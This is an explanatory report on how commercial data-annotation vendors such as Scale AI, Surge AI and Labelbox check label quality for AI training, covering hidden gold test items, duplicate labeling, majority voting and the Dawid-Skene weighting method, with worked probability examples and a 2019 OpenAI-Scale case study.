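# How commercial data-annotation vendors check the quality of their labels

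## What annotation vendors sell and the checks a label passes through

Data annotation means attaching human judgments, called labels, to text, images or other material so that developers can train or test AI models on the result. A label can be a one-word tag on a photograph or a lawyer's worked solution to a contract problem. Some AI developers employ people to produce labels, but many buy them from annotation vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Labelbox, which recruit and pay annotators, assign the work and check it before delivery.

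Checking labels is a large part of what customers pay annotation vendors to do. A developer that orders thousands of labels cannot reread them all, and wrong labels can harm a model during training without the developer noticing. The developer therefore depends on quality controls that it mostly does not run itself.

### Buyers, vendors and annotators

The largest customers are the companies that build general-purpose models. Contrary Research, the research arm of an investment firm, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral AI as past or present customers of Surge AI, and puts Meta's spending with Surge in 2024 at $150 million. Most of these companies also buy from Surge's rivals and can move work between vendors quickly, so vendors have a strong reason to keep them satisfied. Businesses outside the AI industry have begun to buy too. In *Organizing human intelligence for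 the entire economy*, Foody (2026), chief executive of the vendor Mercor, writes that Fortune 500 companies now use the testing and training services Mercor first built for AI laboratories.

Annotators work under different arrangements. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, contrasts outsourcing firms such as Sama, which employed annotators in Nairobi offices, with platforms such as Scale AI's Outlier, which hire independent contractors and pay them by the task. Arends also cites a count by the Dutch research centre SOMO of almost 500 companies in data collection and labeling, and describes contracts that pass through subsidiaries in India or the Philippines. Several companies may therefore separate a customer from the person who made a label. At the expensive end of the market, the annotators are professionals. According to Contrary Research, Surge's subsidiary Data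 Annotation advertised $25 to $50 an hour for general work in August 2026 and $75 to $150 for specialists in engineering, law, medicine and finance.

The main vendors' fortunes differed widely in late 2026. According to Contrary Research, Scale AI lost OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI as customers after Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. Scale named a new CEO in July 2026, which Dina (2026), in *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO*, interpreted as a turn towards business software. In December it cut dozens of jobs in the team that serves AI laboratories, according to a Business Insider story summarized in Mint's *Scale AI layoffs*. Surge AI reported revenue of $1.2 billion for 2024 and had published no newer figure as of August 2026. Mercor raised $750 million in November at a valuation of $20 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now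 Worth $4.2 Billion Each* reports Foody's claim of $3 billion in annualized gross revenue, which is the latest month's $250 million multiplied by twelve. Labelbox's undated product page, *Maximize data quality*, offers customers either labeling software for their own staff or a labeling service that Labelbox runs. Appen, an Australian company, is growing only in its China segment. Its *H1 FY26 results* (2026) put revenue for the six months to June at $119.9 million, up 17%, while its *Directors’ report* (2026) shows a fall of 26.9% outside that segment.

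### The products

The simplest product is the classification label, for which an annotator picks a category from a list. Google's GoEmotions dataset, for example, labels Reddit posts by the emotion they express. In a preference comparison, the annotator reads two or more answers to the same question and says which is best. Contrary Research reports that Surge's annotators also explain their choice.

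Developers use comparisons to build a reward model, a second model that takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. In the usual method, training adjusts the reward model until its scores predict the annotators' choices. The predicted probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r(A) and r(B) are the two scores. Equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The chatbot then writes fresh answers to many questions, the reward model scores them, and a further round of training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback. No annotator sees most of those fresh answers. Random slips in the comparisons tend to cancel out, at the price of a weaker signal, but a habit that annotators share, such as a liking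 for long answers, goes into the scores and from there into the chatbot.

Customers order written answers when they want the chatbot to imitate good work. An annotator writes the reply the chatbot should have given, and the developer trains the chatbot directly on that reply. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

A rubric is a list of criteria for grading answers to a particular question, such as whether the answer mentions the deductible or avoids promising a payout. A human or model grader marks each criterion as met or unmet, and the marks add up to a score. Since one rubric can grade any number of answers to its question, a bad criterion can do more harm than a bad comparison. For expert problems, a specialist writes a difficult question with a checkable solution, and a grader or a program compares the model's result with it. Surge and Mercor also build reinforcement-learning environments,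 which are simulated workplaces where an AI agent practises tasks and is rewarded for doing them properly.

Alex Ratner, chief executive of the vendor Snorkel AI, told Reuters in September 2026 that demand has moved towards the harder items on this list (CNA, *Exclusive-Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand*). He said that experts at his company devise the tasks and rubrics, while AI does much of the quality assurance.

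### From guidelines to delivery

Suppose a chatbot developer orders 10,000 preference comparisons from a vendor. For each one, an annotator reads a question about insurance and two of the chatbot's answers, A and B, and chooses the better answer. Under the developer's guidelines, the more accurate answer is better. If both are equally accurate, the more complete one is better, and if they are also equally complete, the shorter one is.

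The vendor screens annotators before they see any of the 10,000 items. Labelbox's *Inside the data factory* (2024) lists four rounds (a review of degrees and experience, a skills assessment, a simulation of the real work, and a technical interview) and gives an acceptance rate of 3%. Data Annotation gives applicants tests that mimic the job. Bianet, a Turkish news site, describes video interviews in which an AI avatar rates both the candidate's answers and manner of speaking, and it reports Mercor's claim to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants. These rates are weak evidence of quality, since they fall whenever more unsuitable people apply. For the insurance order, the vendor would want people who can spot a false statement about a deductible, and it would then train them on the guidelines with worked examples.

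While annotators work, the vendor mixes gold items into their queues. These are comparisons that look like the others, but the vendor has already decided the right answer. Surge uses such hidden quizzes, according to Contrary Research. Gold items test the annotator but can't show whether an ordinary item has the right label. To check that, the vendor can give the same item to two people. In the procedure Labelbox describes, neither person sees the other's choice. Software compares the two choices, and if they differ, an expert decides or sends the item back with comments. This check misses any mistake that both annotators make.

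In review, someone the vendor trusts more than the annotator can approve the label, correct it or return it. Automated checks supplement review. Labelbox checks for logical inconsistencies and outliers, and it uses a language model to compare annotators' written explanations with reference answers and flag poor matches for a person to review. In the insurance order, such a check might catch an annotator who chose A but wrote a reason that praises B.

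When a batch is complete, senior staff at the vendor reassess a random sample and use its error rate to estimate the error rate of the rest. The batch then goes to the customer, who accepts it or sends it back. Labelbox says its customers pay only for data that meets the agreed standard of quality, throughput and efficiency. Throughout the process, the vendor keeps a running score for each annotator and uses it to decide who gets harder work or closer supervision.

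Real pipelines are less orderly than this. Vendors keep adding gold items throughout a project, and they may review only some of the annotated items. Scale AI groups its checks by what they examine instead of by when they happen. Its applied research team describes three levels in the June 2026 post *How We Engineer World-Class Data at Scale*.

At the task level, AI agents in Scale's Archie system compare each annotation with the project's quality rules, and human experts handle the edge cases. For the insurance order, each of the 10,000 choices would be judged separately.

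Dataset-level checks cover faults that no single item contains. If 9,000 of the comparisons concerned car insurance, every label could be right and the chatbot would still learn little about home or health policies. Scale measures the variety of topics, the naturalness of the phrasing, difficulty, redundancy, and signs that a model could game the data. It combines the results into one score, which it says predicts how much the dataset will improve the customer's model. In its post, Scale does not compare predicted with actual improvement.

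Scale also checks whether each annotator did honest work and suits the project. One detector estimates how likely it is that a language model wrote a response, another looks for behaviour typical of low effort, and a filter removes gibberish. Another model matches people to projects based on their background and past work, so a computer science graduate might begin with basic coding evaluations and move on to harder ones. These checks can catch someone whose labels look fine. For example, an annotator who pastes the two insurance answers into another chatbot and copies its verdict may well choose correctly, but the customer paid for a human opinion.

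Scale's post does not mention hidden test items or duplicate labeling. The company may have changed its methods or described only some of them, and an outsider cannot tell which. Vendors publish little about their pipelines, and what they do publish is also advertising. Scale's post opens with the statement that laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass and closes with an invitation to hire the company. Labelbox notes how little public discussion there is of measuring data quality, in an article that ends by inviting readers to sign up. Surge works under confidentiality agreements, and Contrary Research notes that the Data Annotation site never mentions Surge by name. A vendor's claim that it uses a particular step is fairly good evidence that it does, since a customer can ask to see it. Success rates deserve less trust, because the vendor chooses which ones to publish and how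 to count them.

### What a check could measure

Suppose one of the 10,000 items passes these checks with the label "A is better". The checks might have confirmed the label's agreement with the guidelines, meaning that a careful reader applying the written instructions would also choose A. They might have confirmed its factual correctness, meaning that A's claims are truer than B's, or that A is more useful to the person who asked, meaning that it does more to solve the problem behind the question.

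On many items these coincide, but they differ on the following pair, which is also invented. A user writes that a pipe burst under the sink last night and the kitchen floor is soaked, and asks whether home insurance covers it. Answer A explains over four paragraphs that home policies usually cover sudden leaks but not slow ones, that the deductible applies, that the insurer may pay for the floor but not for the pipe, and that mould often has a separate limit. Answer B says in three sentences that a burst pipe is usually covered, that the user should turn off the water and photograph the damage before clearing up, and that they should call the insurer today because a late report can put the claim at risk. In this example, every statement in both answers is true, and the guidelines define completeness as the number of relevant policy conditions an answer mentions.

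An annotator who follows the guidelines finds the two answers equally accurate, then chooses A because it covers more conditions, before considering brevity. A fact-checker has no reason to choose either one. B is probably more useful to the person with the wet kitchen.

In measurement theory, reliability is whether repeated measurements give the same result, and validity is whether a measurement captures what it is meant to capture. If the vendor showed this pair to fifty annotators and forty-nine chose A, the label would be highly reliable. It would also be a valid measure of what the guidelines ask for, but a poor measure of what helps the user.

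Labelbox draws a similar distinction between precision and accuracy, using the example of darts, where precise throws land close together and accurate throws land on the target. Where a question has no clear right answer, Labelbox writes, the model's creator is "the ultimate judge", so accuracy amounts to closeness to the customer's view. A vendor can compute reliability from the labels alone, but checking validity requires outside evidence. For the facts, that evidence could be the text of an insurance policy, while for usefulness it would have to be feedback from the person who asked.

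## Hidden test items with known answers

Unlike a second annotator or a reviewer, a gold item gives the vendor an answer that was fixed before the annotator started work. The vendor scores the annotator against these answers and uses the score to infer how well the same person labels everything else. This inference holds only if the annotator takes as much care over ordinary items as over gold ones, and if the gold items are about as hard as the rest. Vendors disguise gold items to secure equal care. Equal difficulty is harder to arrange, and this causes most of the method's weaknesses.

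### From answer key to removal

The simplest way to make gold items is by hand. *SemStyle* (2018), a paper on captioning images in different styles, describes doing this on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower. The researchers labeled a small selection of questions themselves and chose clear examples. Later they added questions that all three annotators had answered the same way. They needed the extra items because CrowdFlower never showed a person the same gold item twice, so the number of gold items limited how much each person could do. For example, if one item in five is gold and the set holds 40, each person can label at most 160 ordinary items.

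A vendor can also collect gold items from work that trusted people are already doing. Khan's *How Do You Grade the Graders?* describes such a system at the health-AI company Qure.ai, which hired three annotators to transcribe calls to a health hotline in Mozambique, translate them and extract facts from them. A call becomes gold once doctors, administrators or the most senior annotator have completed all three tasks for it, so the gold set grows without anyone having to maintain a list. The system stores a copy of the trusted answer when the call enters someone's batch, so later corrections to the answer don't change scores already issued.

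Qure.ai puts 3 gold calls into each batch of 30, and the annotator cannot tell which they are. Other projects use a higher proportion of test items. In *Crowdsourcing scoring of immunohistochemistry images* (2016), which used images of stained tissue, contributors first had to pass a quiz. They then saw one test image with every four ordinary ones, presented in the same way. In the order for 10,000 insurance comparisons, a gold item might pair a correct answer with one that gets the deductible wrong.

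Comparisons are easy to score because the annotator either picked the known answer or did not. Free text needs other measures, because two good translations may share almost no words. Khan counts the characters someone would have to correct in a transcript, uses a language model trained to judge translations, and compares extracted facts field by field. The pass marks, which Khan calls educated guesses, are 85% for transcripts and 90% for translations and facts. The pass mark was only 60% in the tissue-image project and 70% in the caption project. These marks are not comparable, because 60% on hard questions may be harder to reach than 90% on easy ones.

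An annotator who scores below the required mark usually loses access to the project, and the vendor may discard the person's earlier labels and order new ones. Some vendors are more lenient and first return the work with comments or give more tests. Vendors often consider other signals along with gold results before they decide. The answer key can also be wrong, and until it is corrected, it penalizes annotators who answered carefully and rewards those who made the same error as its author. On a few of the caption project's gold questions, annotators repeatedly made the same mistakes, and the researchers revised or removed those questions. CrowdFlower also let annotators challenge a gold answer.

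### Scale AI's tests for OpenAI

An unusually full public account of gold items at a vendor comes from a 2019 project that both the vendor, Scale AI, and the customer, OpenAI, wrote about. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) used human choices to train OpenAI's language model GPT-2. In some tasks the model continued a passage from a book in a happy or vividly descriptive way, and in others it summarized a news article or Reddit post. It wrote four versions each time, and a Scale AI annotator picked the best. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and then trained GPT-2 to score well on it.

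OpenAI wanted the labels while GPT-2 was still training. As the model changed, it wrote text unlike anything the reward model had learned from, so the researchers kept sending new samples to annotators and retraining the reward model on their answers. Scale AI says OpenAI required about 5,000 labels an hour, with a delay of under 30 minutes.

That speed ruled out Scale's usual safeguards. On most projects, Scale passed each task through several people, held the finished batch while it learned more about the annotators, and relabeled the items it trusted least. For OpenAI, Scale returned each answer as soon as one annotator had given it. (OpenAI did have five people answer 5% of the questions, to measure agreement.) Scale therefore had to rely on gold items, which it calls benchmark tasks, for much of the checking that second opinions normally provided.

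Scale's quality team had usually written gold items by hand. In this case, doing so would have delayed every new experiment, and the questions were so subjective that staff had trouble finding any with a clear answer, so Scale automated the process. Its software took a small share of the tasks in a new project and gave each one to several of the most trusted annotators. If almost all of them chose the same response, the task became a gold item with that response as its answer. Scale opened the project to its wider workforce only when it had enough gold items. Ziegler and colleagues add that the trusted annotators learned the task from written instructions, and that OpenAI gave Scale about 100 comparisons that the researchers had labeled.

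Scale at first mixed in gold items at a fixed rate, but it took a long time to notice when a good annotator was having a bad day. It then began serving more gold items as soon as an annotator's quality seemed to dip. According to Ziegler and colleagues, the rate also depended on how confident Scale was that the annotator could handle a given category of task.

Scale also set up alerts for when agreement between annotators, the number of labels per hour or the average time per task left its expected range. Staff audited annotators whose gold scores were close to the cut-off, to see whether the software was removing good annotators or keeping bad ones. Every day, annotators also relabeled a small sample that OpenAI's researchers had already labeled, and an alert went off if the results fell below Scale's target. Scale's gold items came from its own annotators, so this daily sample was a separate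 check on whether those annotators had understood what OpenAI wanted.

On the descriptiveness task, monitoring revealed a problem that the gold scores alone could not have exposed. An audit showed a drop in quality, and the average time per task had begun to fall. Scale AI found that the most descriptive of the four continuations was very often also the longest. An annotator could pick the longest option without reading closely, stay within Scale's tolerance on the gold items, and earn far more than by working honestly. Mining by consensus may have made the problem worse, because trusted annotators readily agree on a long, detailed continuation. Scale responded by adding gold items in which the longest option was wrong and giving them extra weight.

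A similar problem in the summaries went uncorrected. Annotators preferred the model's summaries to ones written by humans 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% on news articles, though the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% on news. OpenAI had told annotators to penalize inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. In OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), Ziegler and colleagues write that they disagreed with the annotators and thought the human summaries captured the overall message better. They suspect that some annotators simply checked whether a summary was copied, which is quick, and write that they failed to detect and penalize this behaviour because quality control was harder at such speed.

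Scale writes that gold items let it guarantee that no customer receives work from an annotator below the quality threshold. But Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, a Scale customer, report that by the time Scale identified a poor worker, some of that person's labels might already have gone into the reward model. Both accounts can be true if the guarantee covers only annotators Scale already knows to be below the threshold. The second account matters more to a customer. OpenAI also reports that it often discovered drops in data quality only after a training run had finished.

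After the project, two of the researchers labeled 100 of the questions that five annotators had answered. The table gives the chance that two people picked the same option out of the four.

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two annotators | 38% | 46% |
| A researcher and an annotator | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

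The paper's main text gives 38% and 46% as the agreement between researchers and annotators, but the appendix gives them as the agreement between pairs of annotators. The labels were clearly better than chance and clearly worse than the researchers' own. On the summaries, annotators agreed with each other somewhat more than with the researchers. This fits the suspicion that they shared a standard of their own, though the margins of error are 2 points for pairs of annotators and 5 for the comparison with researchers.

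The gold items also became easier to tell apart from the ordinary ones as training went on, because they contained text by the original GPT-2 while the ordinary items came from a model that kept changing. OpenAI had first asked for ratings from 1 to 10, but these made annotators hard to score, since two good annotators may use the scale differently and ratings drifted as the model improved. A choice among four options is cruder but easier to score.

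OpenAI concluded that it should collect labels in batches, with time for checking in between. Scale viewed the results more favourably and, soon after the project, extended automatic gold mining to all its language and categorization work. Its pipeline may be different in 2026.

### How many test items a decision needs

A score on a few gold items is a noisy measurement. Suppose a vendor gives each annotator 20 gold comparisons and requires 16 right answers. If an annotator is right with probability p on every item, independently of the others, the chance of passing is the sum, over i from 16 to 20, of

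C(20, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(20 − i),

where C(20, i) is the number of ways to choose which i answers are right. An annotator who is right 85% of the time passes with probability 0.83. One who is right 70% of the time passes with probability 0.24. So the vendor loses about one in six of the better annotators and keeps about one in four of the worse.

| Test | Right 85% of the time | Right 70% of the time |
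| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 items, pass mark 14 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 20 items, pass mark 16 | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| 20 items, pass mark 18 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| 100 items, pass mark 80 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

Raising the pass mark on a 20-item test removes more poor annotators but also more good ones, and lowering it does the reverse. Using 100 items with the same 80% pass mark reduces both kinds of error. In a workforce of 80 good annotators who are 85% accurate and 20 poor ones who are 70% accurate, the 20-item test removes about 29 people, of whom nearly 14 are good annotators. The 100-item test removes about 25, of whom 5 are good. Random guessing is much easier to detect, since someone guessing between two answers scores at least 16 out of 20 only about once in 170 attempts.

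How the vendor groups results also matters. If it gives the same 100 items as five separate tests of 20 and removes anyone who fails once, an annotator who is right 85% of the time has a 0.39 probability of passing all five. If the vendor pools the results into one score, the probability is 0.93. But pooling takes time. At Qure.ai's rate of 3 gold calls per batch and at most two batches a day, an annotator needs at least 17 working days to complete 100 gold items.

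The same arithmetic shows what a shortcut is worth. Suppose the longest option is the right one in 85% of gold items. Someone who always picks it then passes the 20-item test 83% of the time, exactly like an honest annotator who is right 85% of the time. If the vendor changes the set until the longest option is right in only half the items, the shortcut almost always fails. (These percentages are invented, as Scale did not publish its own.)

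Each gold item also takes the place of a label the customer could have used. Liu, Steyvers and Ihler, in *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing*, worked out the best balance for a related problem, in which people estimate quantities such as prices. They assume that each answer is the true value, plus a bias that is constant for that person, plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. Everyone answers ℓ items, of which k are gold. The organizer estimates each person's bias as their average error on the gold items, subtracts it from their other answers, and then averages the corrected answers of the r people who judged each ordinary item. The expected squared error is

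(σ² / r) × (1 + 1/k),

where σ² is the variance of the noise. Adding gold items makes 1/k smaller, but it leaves fewer ordinary answers, so r falls in proportion to ℓ − k. The error is smallest when k is close to the square root of ℓ. Someone who answers 100 items should therefore see about 10 gold ones, and someone who answers 400 should see about 20.

The rule applies to numerical estimates when items are assigned at random and everyone answers the same number. If people differ in how noisy they are as well as in bias, the best number of gold items per person rises to about √(3ℓ), where ℓ is the number of answers each person gives, or 17 in 100. The rule also assumes that the organizer judges people by their gold items alone. Software that uses all the answers to estimate people's biases and the true values together needs only about ℓ/√n gold items, where n is the number of ordinary items.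 With 100 answers per person and 2,500 ordinary items, that is 2. But when Liu, Steyvers and Ihler deliberately gave such software the wrong model of how people err, it needed almost half of all items to be gold and still did worse than the simpler method.

The rule was also tested on two sets of real answers. In the first, 386 people had predicted the results of American football games, and the best number of gold items was close to the rule's prediction. In the second, 155 students guessed the prices of household goods, and the best number was higher than the rule predicted, though using too few reduced accuracy only slightly. Every student's guesses were too low on average. A few items with known prices revealed this, but comparing the students only with one another would not have. This is a good argument for including at least some gold items in any project.

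The square-root rule minimizes the error in the final estimates, so it is a poor guide for a vendor deciding which annotators to remove. With ten gold items in 100 and a pass mark of 8, 82% of annotators who are right 85% of the time would pass, but so would 38% of those who are right 70% of the time.

### Why the score says little about hard cases

Adding more gold items makes a score less noisy but does not correct the bias from an unrepresentative set. When a vendor picks items because trusted people agree on them, it leaves out the items they disagree on, which tend to be hard or ambiguous, so the score estimates accuracy on easy work.

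Gold items that are all easy can hide large differences between annotators. Suppose 7,000 of the 10,000 insurance comparisons are easy and 3,000 are hard, and all the gold items resemble the easy ones. Two annotators are both right on 95% of the easy comparisons, but on the hard ones, one is right 85% of the time and the other 55%, barely better than chance. Both have expected gold scores of 95%, and adding more gold items of the same kind won't separate them. Their real accuracy over the whole order is 92% and 83%. If each labeled all of it, the first would make 450 mistakes on the hard comparisons and the second 1,350.

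Scale AI acknowledges that its mined gold items no longer represent the tasks they came from, because unambiguous tasks are more likely to reach consensus. It accepted this for OpenAI because it wanted to remove malicious and under-qualified annotators while leaving room for honest differences of preference. Only a careless or unqualified person is likely to get a clear item wrong, whereas an ambiguous item would penalize people for having a different opinion. Scale also mentions item response theory, which models the chance of a right answer from both the person's ability and the question's difficulty.

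Scale's reasoning holds up for its stated purpose, but it doesn't justify a vendor quoting a gold score as the accuracy of its data. The OpenAI project shows how much the two can differ. The two researchers, who knew what they wanted and were trying to be consistent, chose the same option only about 60% of the time, so a large part of the work consisted of comparisons too unclear to use as gold items. The unclear comparisons also mattered a good deal for training, because many of the project's comparisons were between similar outputs of the same model.

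Vendors can make gold sets harder. Qure.ai treats a call as gold because of who annotated it, whether or not anyone else agreed, so difficult recordings can enter the set. This makes the answer key less certain. If a doctor misheard a word, the system will mark down the annotator who heard it correctly. Ziegler and colleagues suggest changing the task. An annotator could describe what is wrong with a summary or propose a correction, and two people who disagree about the worst fault may still accept that each has found a real one. The vendor could then mark more answers with confidence, but such answers take longer to write and score.

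### Annotators who respond to the test

The pass-mark calculations treat an annotator's accuracy as fixed, but annotators can decide how hard to work once they know how the vendor will judge them. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, study that decision with a principal-agent model, which economists use when one party pays another for effort it cannot observe. In the model, the company announces a base payment and a bonus, and the annotator then chooses how hard to work. The company estimates that effort from n golden questions and pays the bonus if the estimate is high enough.

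One version of their model extends the formula for preference comparisons. The probability that an annotator picks answer A over answer B becomes

1 / (1 + e^(−θ(r(A) − r(B)))),

where θ stands for effort and runs from 0 to 1. Full effort gives back the original formula. At half effort, a lead of 2 points for A means that the annotator picks it 73% of the time instead of 88%, and at zero effort the figure is 50%.

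Asking more golden questions reduces errors in awarding the bonus more slowly than it would if annotators' effort stayed fixed. With fixed effort, the variance of the pass-or-fail result would fall exponentially with the number of questions, n. But an annotator who is almost certain to pass can relax a little, save effort and still very probably collect the bonus. The more questions the company asks, the closer to the pass mark the annotator can safely aim, and near that mark the outcome stays uncertain. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that with the best possible contract the variance shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), a quantity that falls by a factor of about 2.8 when n goes from 20 to 100. The proof assumes that annotators dislike risk, know the contract and choose the effort that suits them best. Real annotators probably calculate less exactly, but those who picked the longest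 option for Scale had similarly found that they could save effort and still expect to be paid.

The researchers draw two criteria for golden questions from the model. The answer should be certain, and the question should have the same format and distribution as ordinary work, so that people treat it the same way. They use a reward model to find candidates and keep the comparisons where its predicted probability is furthest from one half. In most of the six existing preference datasets they tested, the reward model's choice matched the recorded label more than 90% of the time among the 10% of comparisons on which it was most certain. They recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, and suggest that human experts could make the final selection.

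The criteria conflict because picking the most certain comparisons changes the distribution, as Scale's mining did, even if each item still looks ordinary. If a reward model does the picking and has learned to favour long answers, its confidence may be highest where one answer is much longer. The gold set would then reward choosing the longer answer, the shortcut that Scale had to remove.

The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the tests were golden questions that looked like all the others. The other 45 saw the same two questions with an added instruction to select a particular response, a common attention check in surveys.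 The researchers then measured accuracy on the remaining seven questions.

| Type of test | Passed both tests | Failed at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Golden questions | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Questions with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Annotators who passed the disguised questions were 11.1 percentage points more accurate than those who failed them, compared with a gap of 7.0 points for the instructed questions. This only modestly supports disguising the questions. Each person answered seven ordinary questions, so a single answer changes an individual's accuracy by 14 points, and two tests are far fewer than the researchers recommend. They also chose ordinary questions with fairly clear answers, so the experiment could not show whether golden questions predict performance on difficult comparisons. It also does not show that golden questions made anyone work harder, because it compares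 people who passed with people who failed, and careful people would do better on both the golden and the ordinary questions regardless of the bonus.

### Test items shown openly

Some systems tell annotators, as they work, which items were tests and whether they answered them correctly. Researchers call such items visible gold. They train annotators as well as test them, and they suit tasks that people do poorly because they misunderstand the work or get tired.

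Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, studied a task of this kind. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk drew a box around every face in a photograph, and some photographs contained as many as 14. The more faces there were, the more of them workers missed and the less accurate the boxes became. The researchers tried five remedies:

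- pay that rose with the number of faces
- a bonus after the task
- splitting the task into smaller pieces
- having workers improve on earlier workers' boxes
- visible gold at regular intervals

Only visible gold improved quality.

They then found that testing workers both at the start and throughout the work maintained quality better than either alone, and that warnings and bonuses tied to the results helped further. The best version adjusted how often it tested each worker and set different consequences for different levels of performance. It raised the accuracy of the boxes by 5.7% over basic visible gold and by 7.5% over no visible gold. Hettiachchi and colleagues also describe an earlier design by Le and colleagues, which used one visible test for every four questions in a relevance-judging task. The system first warned workers with low accuracy to reread the instructions, then blocked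 them if they did not improve.

A visible gold item is no longer a fair test for an annotator who has seen its answer. Workers can also come to recognize hidden items if a vendor keeps reusing a small set. A vendor that relies on either kind therefore needs a steady supply of new items.

Annotators also learn from feedback whatever the answer key contains. This does little harm when they label faces, because people broadly agree on where a face begins and ends. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite evidence that the choice of training examples can bias later answers, and preference comparisons are more open to this bias. If the insurance vendor used the burst-pipe pair as visible gold, it would tell every annotator who chose the short, practical answer that the long one was correct. Those annotators would probably follow the guidelines more closely and their gold scores would rise, but the chatbot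 would learn to give a customer with a burst pipe four paragraphs about policy conditions.

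## Several annotators on the same item

Unlike gold items, ordinary items have no answer key, so vendors give some of them to several annotators and compare the answers. The vendor can then compute a consensus label for each of these items and a figure for inter-annotator agreement across the project. Both are reliable guides to label quality only if annotators tend to make different mistakes.

### Majority vote

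The simplest consensus label is the answer that most annotators chose. Suppose that an item has two possible answers, that each annotator is right with probability p, and that annotators err independently, so that one person's mistake makes another's no more likely. A majority of three is then right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p),

where p³ is the chance that all three are right and the other term is the chance that exactly two are. If annotators are right 80% of the time, three of them produce a correct majority with probability 0.896 and five with probability 0.942. In the order for 10,000 insurance comparisons, one such annotator per item would leave about 2,000 wrong labels, three would leave 1,040 and five would leave 580. For that last result the customer pays for 50,000 judgments.

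The formula also assumes that all items are equally hard. In the earlier order, 7,000 comparisons are easy and 3,000 are hard, and annotators are right on 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Their overall accuracy is 83%, and for five such people the formula predicts about 375 wrong labels. The real number would be about 1,230. Extra annotators mostly correct errors on the easy comparisons, which had few to begin with. All but 8 of the remaining errors would be on the hard comparisons, where a majority of five is right only 59% of the time.

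A majority vote makes the label less likely to be correct on items that most annotators get wrong. Surge AI gives a logic puzzle as an example. Jack, who is married, is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George, who is not married. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes, because if Anne is married, she is looking at unmarried George, and if she isn't, married Jack is looking at her. About 80% of respondents answer that this cannot be determined, since they aren't told whether Anne is married.

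If each annotator has a 20% chance of solving the puzzle and everyone who fails gives the same wrong answer, a majority of three is right with probability 0.10 and a majority of five with probability 0.06, compared with 0.20 for a single annotator. Surge adds that many labeling platforms would take the consensus as strong evidence, reward the people who got the puzzle wrong and penalize those who solved it. *A Survey on Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing* (Hettiachchi, Kostakos and Goncalves, 2021) also notes that majority vote can fail when only a handful of very accurate workers know the answer. In the insurance order, a common misunderstanding of how deductibles work would be enough to make the majority wrong.

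### Weighting annotators by their errors

A majority vote gives a careless annotator's label as much weight as a careful one's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to weight people's answers by their accuracy without an answer key. They had in mind patient records, where several doctors may take the same history and write down different answers.

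If a vendor knew either the true labels or the mistakes each annotator tends to make, it could estimate the other, but it starts with neither. The Dawid-Skene method starts from a guess at the true labels, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between improving its estimates of the annotators' mistakes and of the true labels. It uses π(k), the share of items whose true label is k, and θⱼ(k, l), the probability that annotator j answers l when the true label is k. The table of θⱼ values is annotator j's error pattern.

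To update the labels, the software takes each item and computes, for every possible label k,

π(k) × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × …,

where y₁, y₂ and so on are the answers the annotators gave. It divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields P(k), the probability that the item's true label is k.

To update the annotators, it computes

θⱼ(k, l) = (sum of P(k) over the items that j labeled l) ÷ (sum of P(k) over all the items that j labeled),

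and resets π(k) to the average of P(k) over all items. Then it returns to the labels, and it stops when the numbers no longer change much.

Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tom judge the same 100 insurance comparisons. All three agree on 50. Rosa disagrees with the other two on 10, Sam on 20, and Tom on the remaining 20. To simplify the arithmetic, suppose also that A and B are equally common in each group, so that a single accuracy figure describes each person.

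If the majority is always right, Rosa is right on 90 comparisons and Sam and Tom on 80 each. Suppose Rosa chose A on one comparison and the others chose B. If A is correct, Rosa was right and the others were both wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.036. If B is correct, the probability is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. The probability that A is correct is therefore 0.036 / (0.036 + 0.064) = 0.36. B is still the better guess, but the software no longer treats it as certain. When it grades the annotators again, Rosa receives 0.36 of a correct answer, instead of 0, for each of the 10 comparisons on which she was outvoted. Her estimated accuracy falls from 0.90 to 0.89, while Sam's and Tom's falls from 0.80 to 0.76.

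With these new accuracies, the probability of A rises to 0.45. It passes 0.5 on the fourth round and settles at 0.72, so the consensus label for these 10 comparisons changes from B to A. The final accuracy estimates are 95% for Rosa and 72% for Sam and Tom. Rosa agrees with each of the others on 70 comparisons, but they agree with each other on only 60, which is evidence that she is the most accurate of the three.

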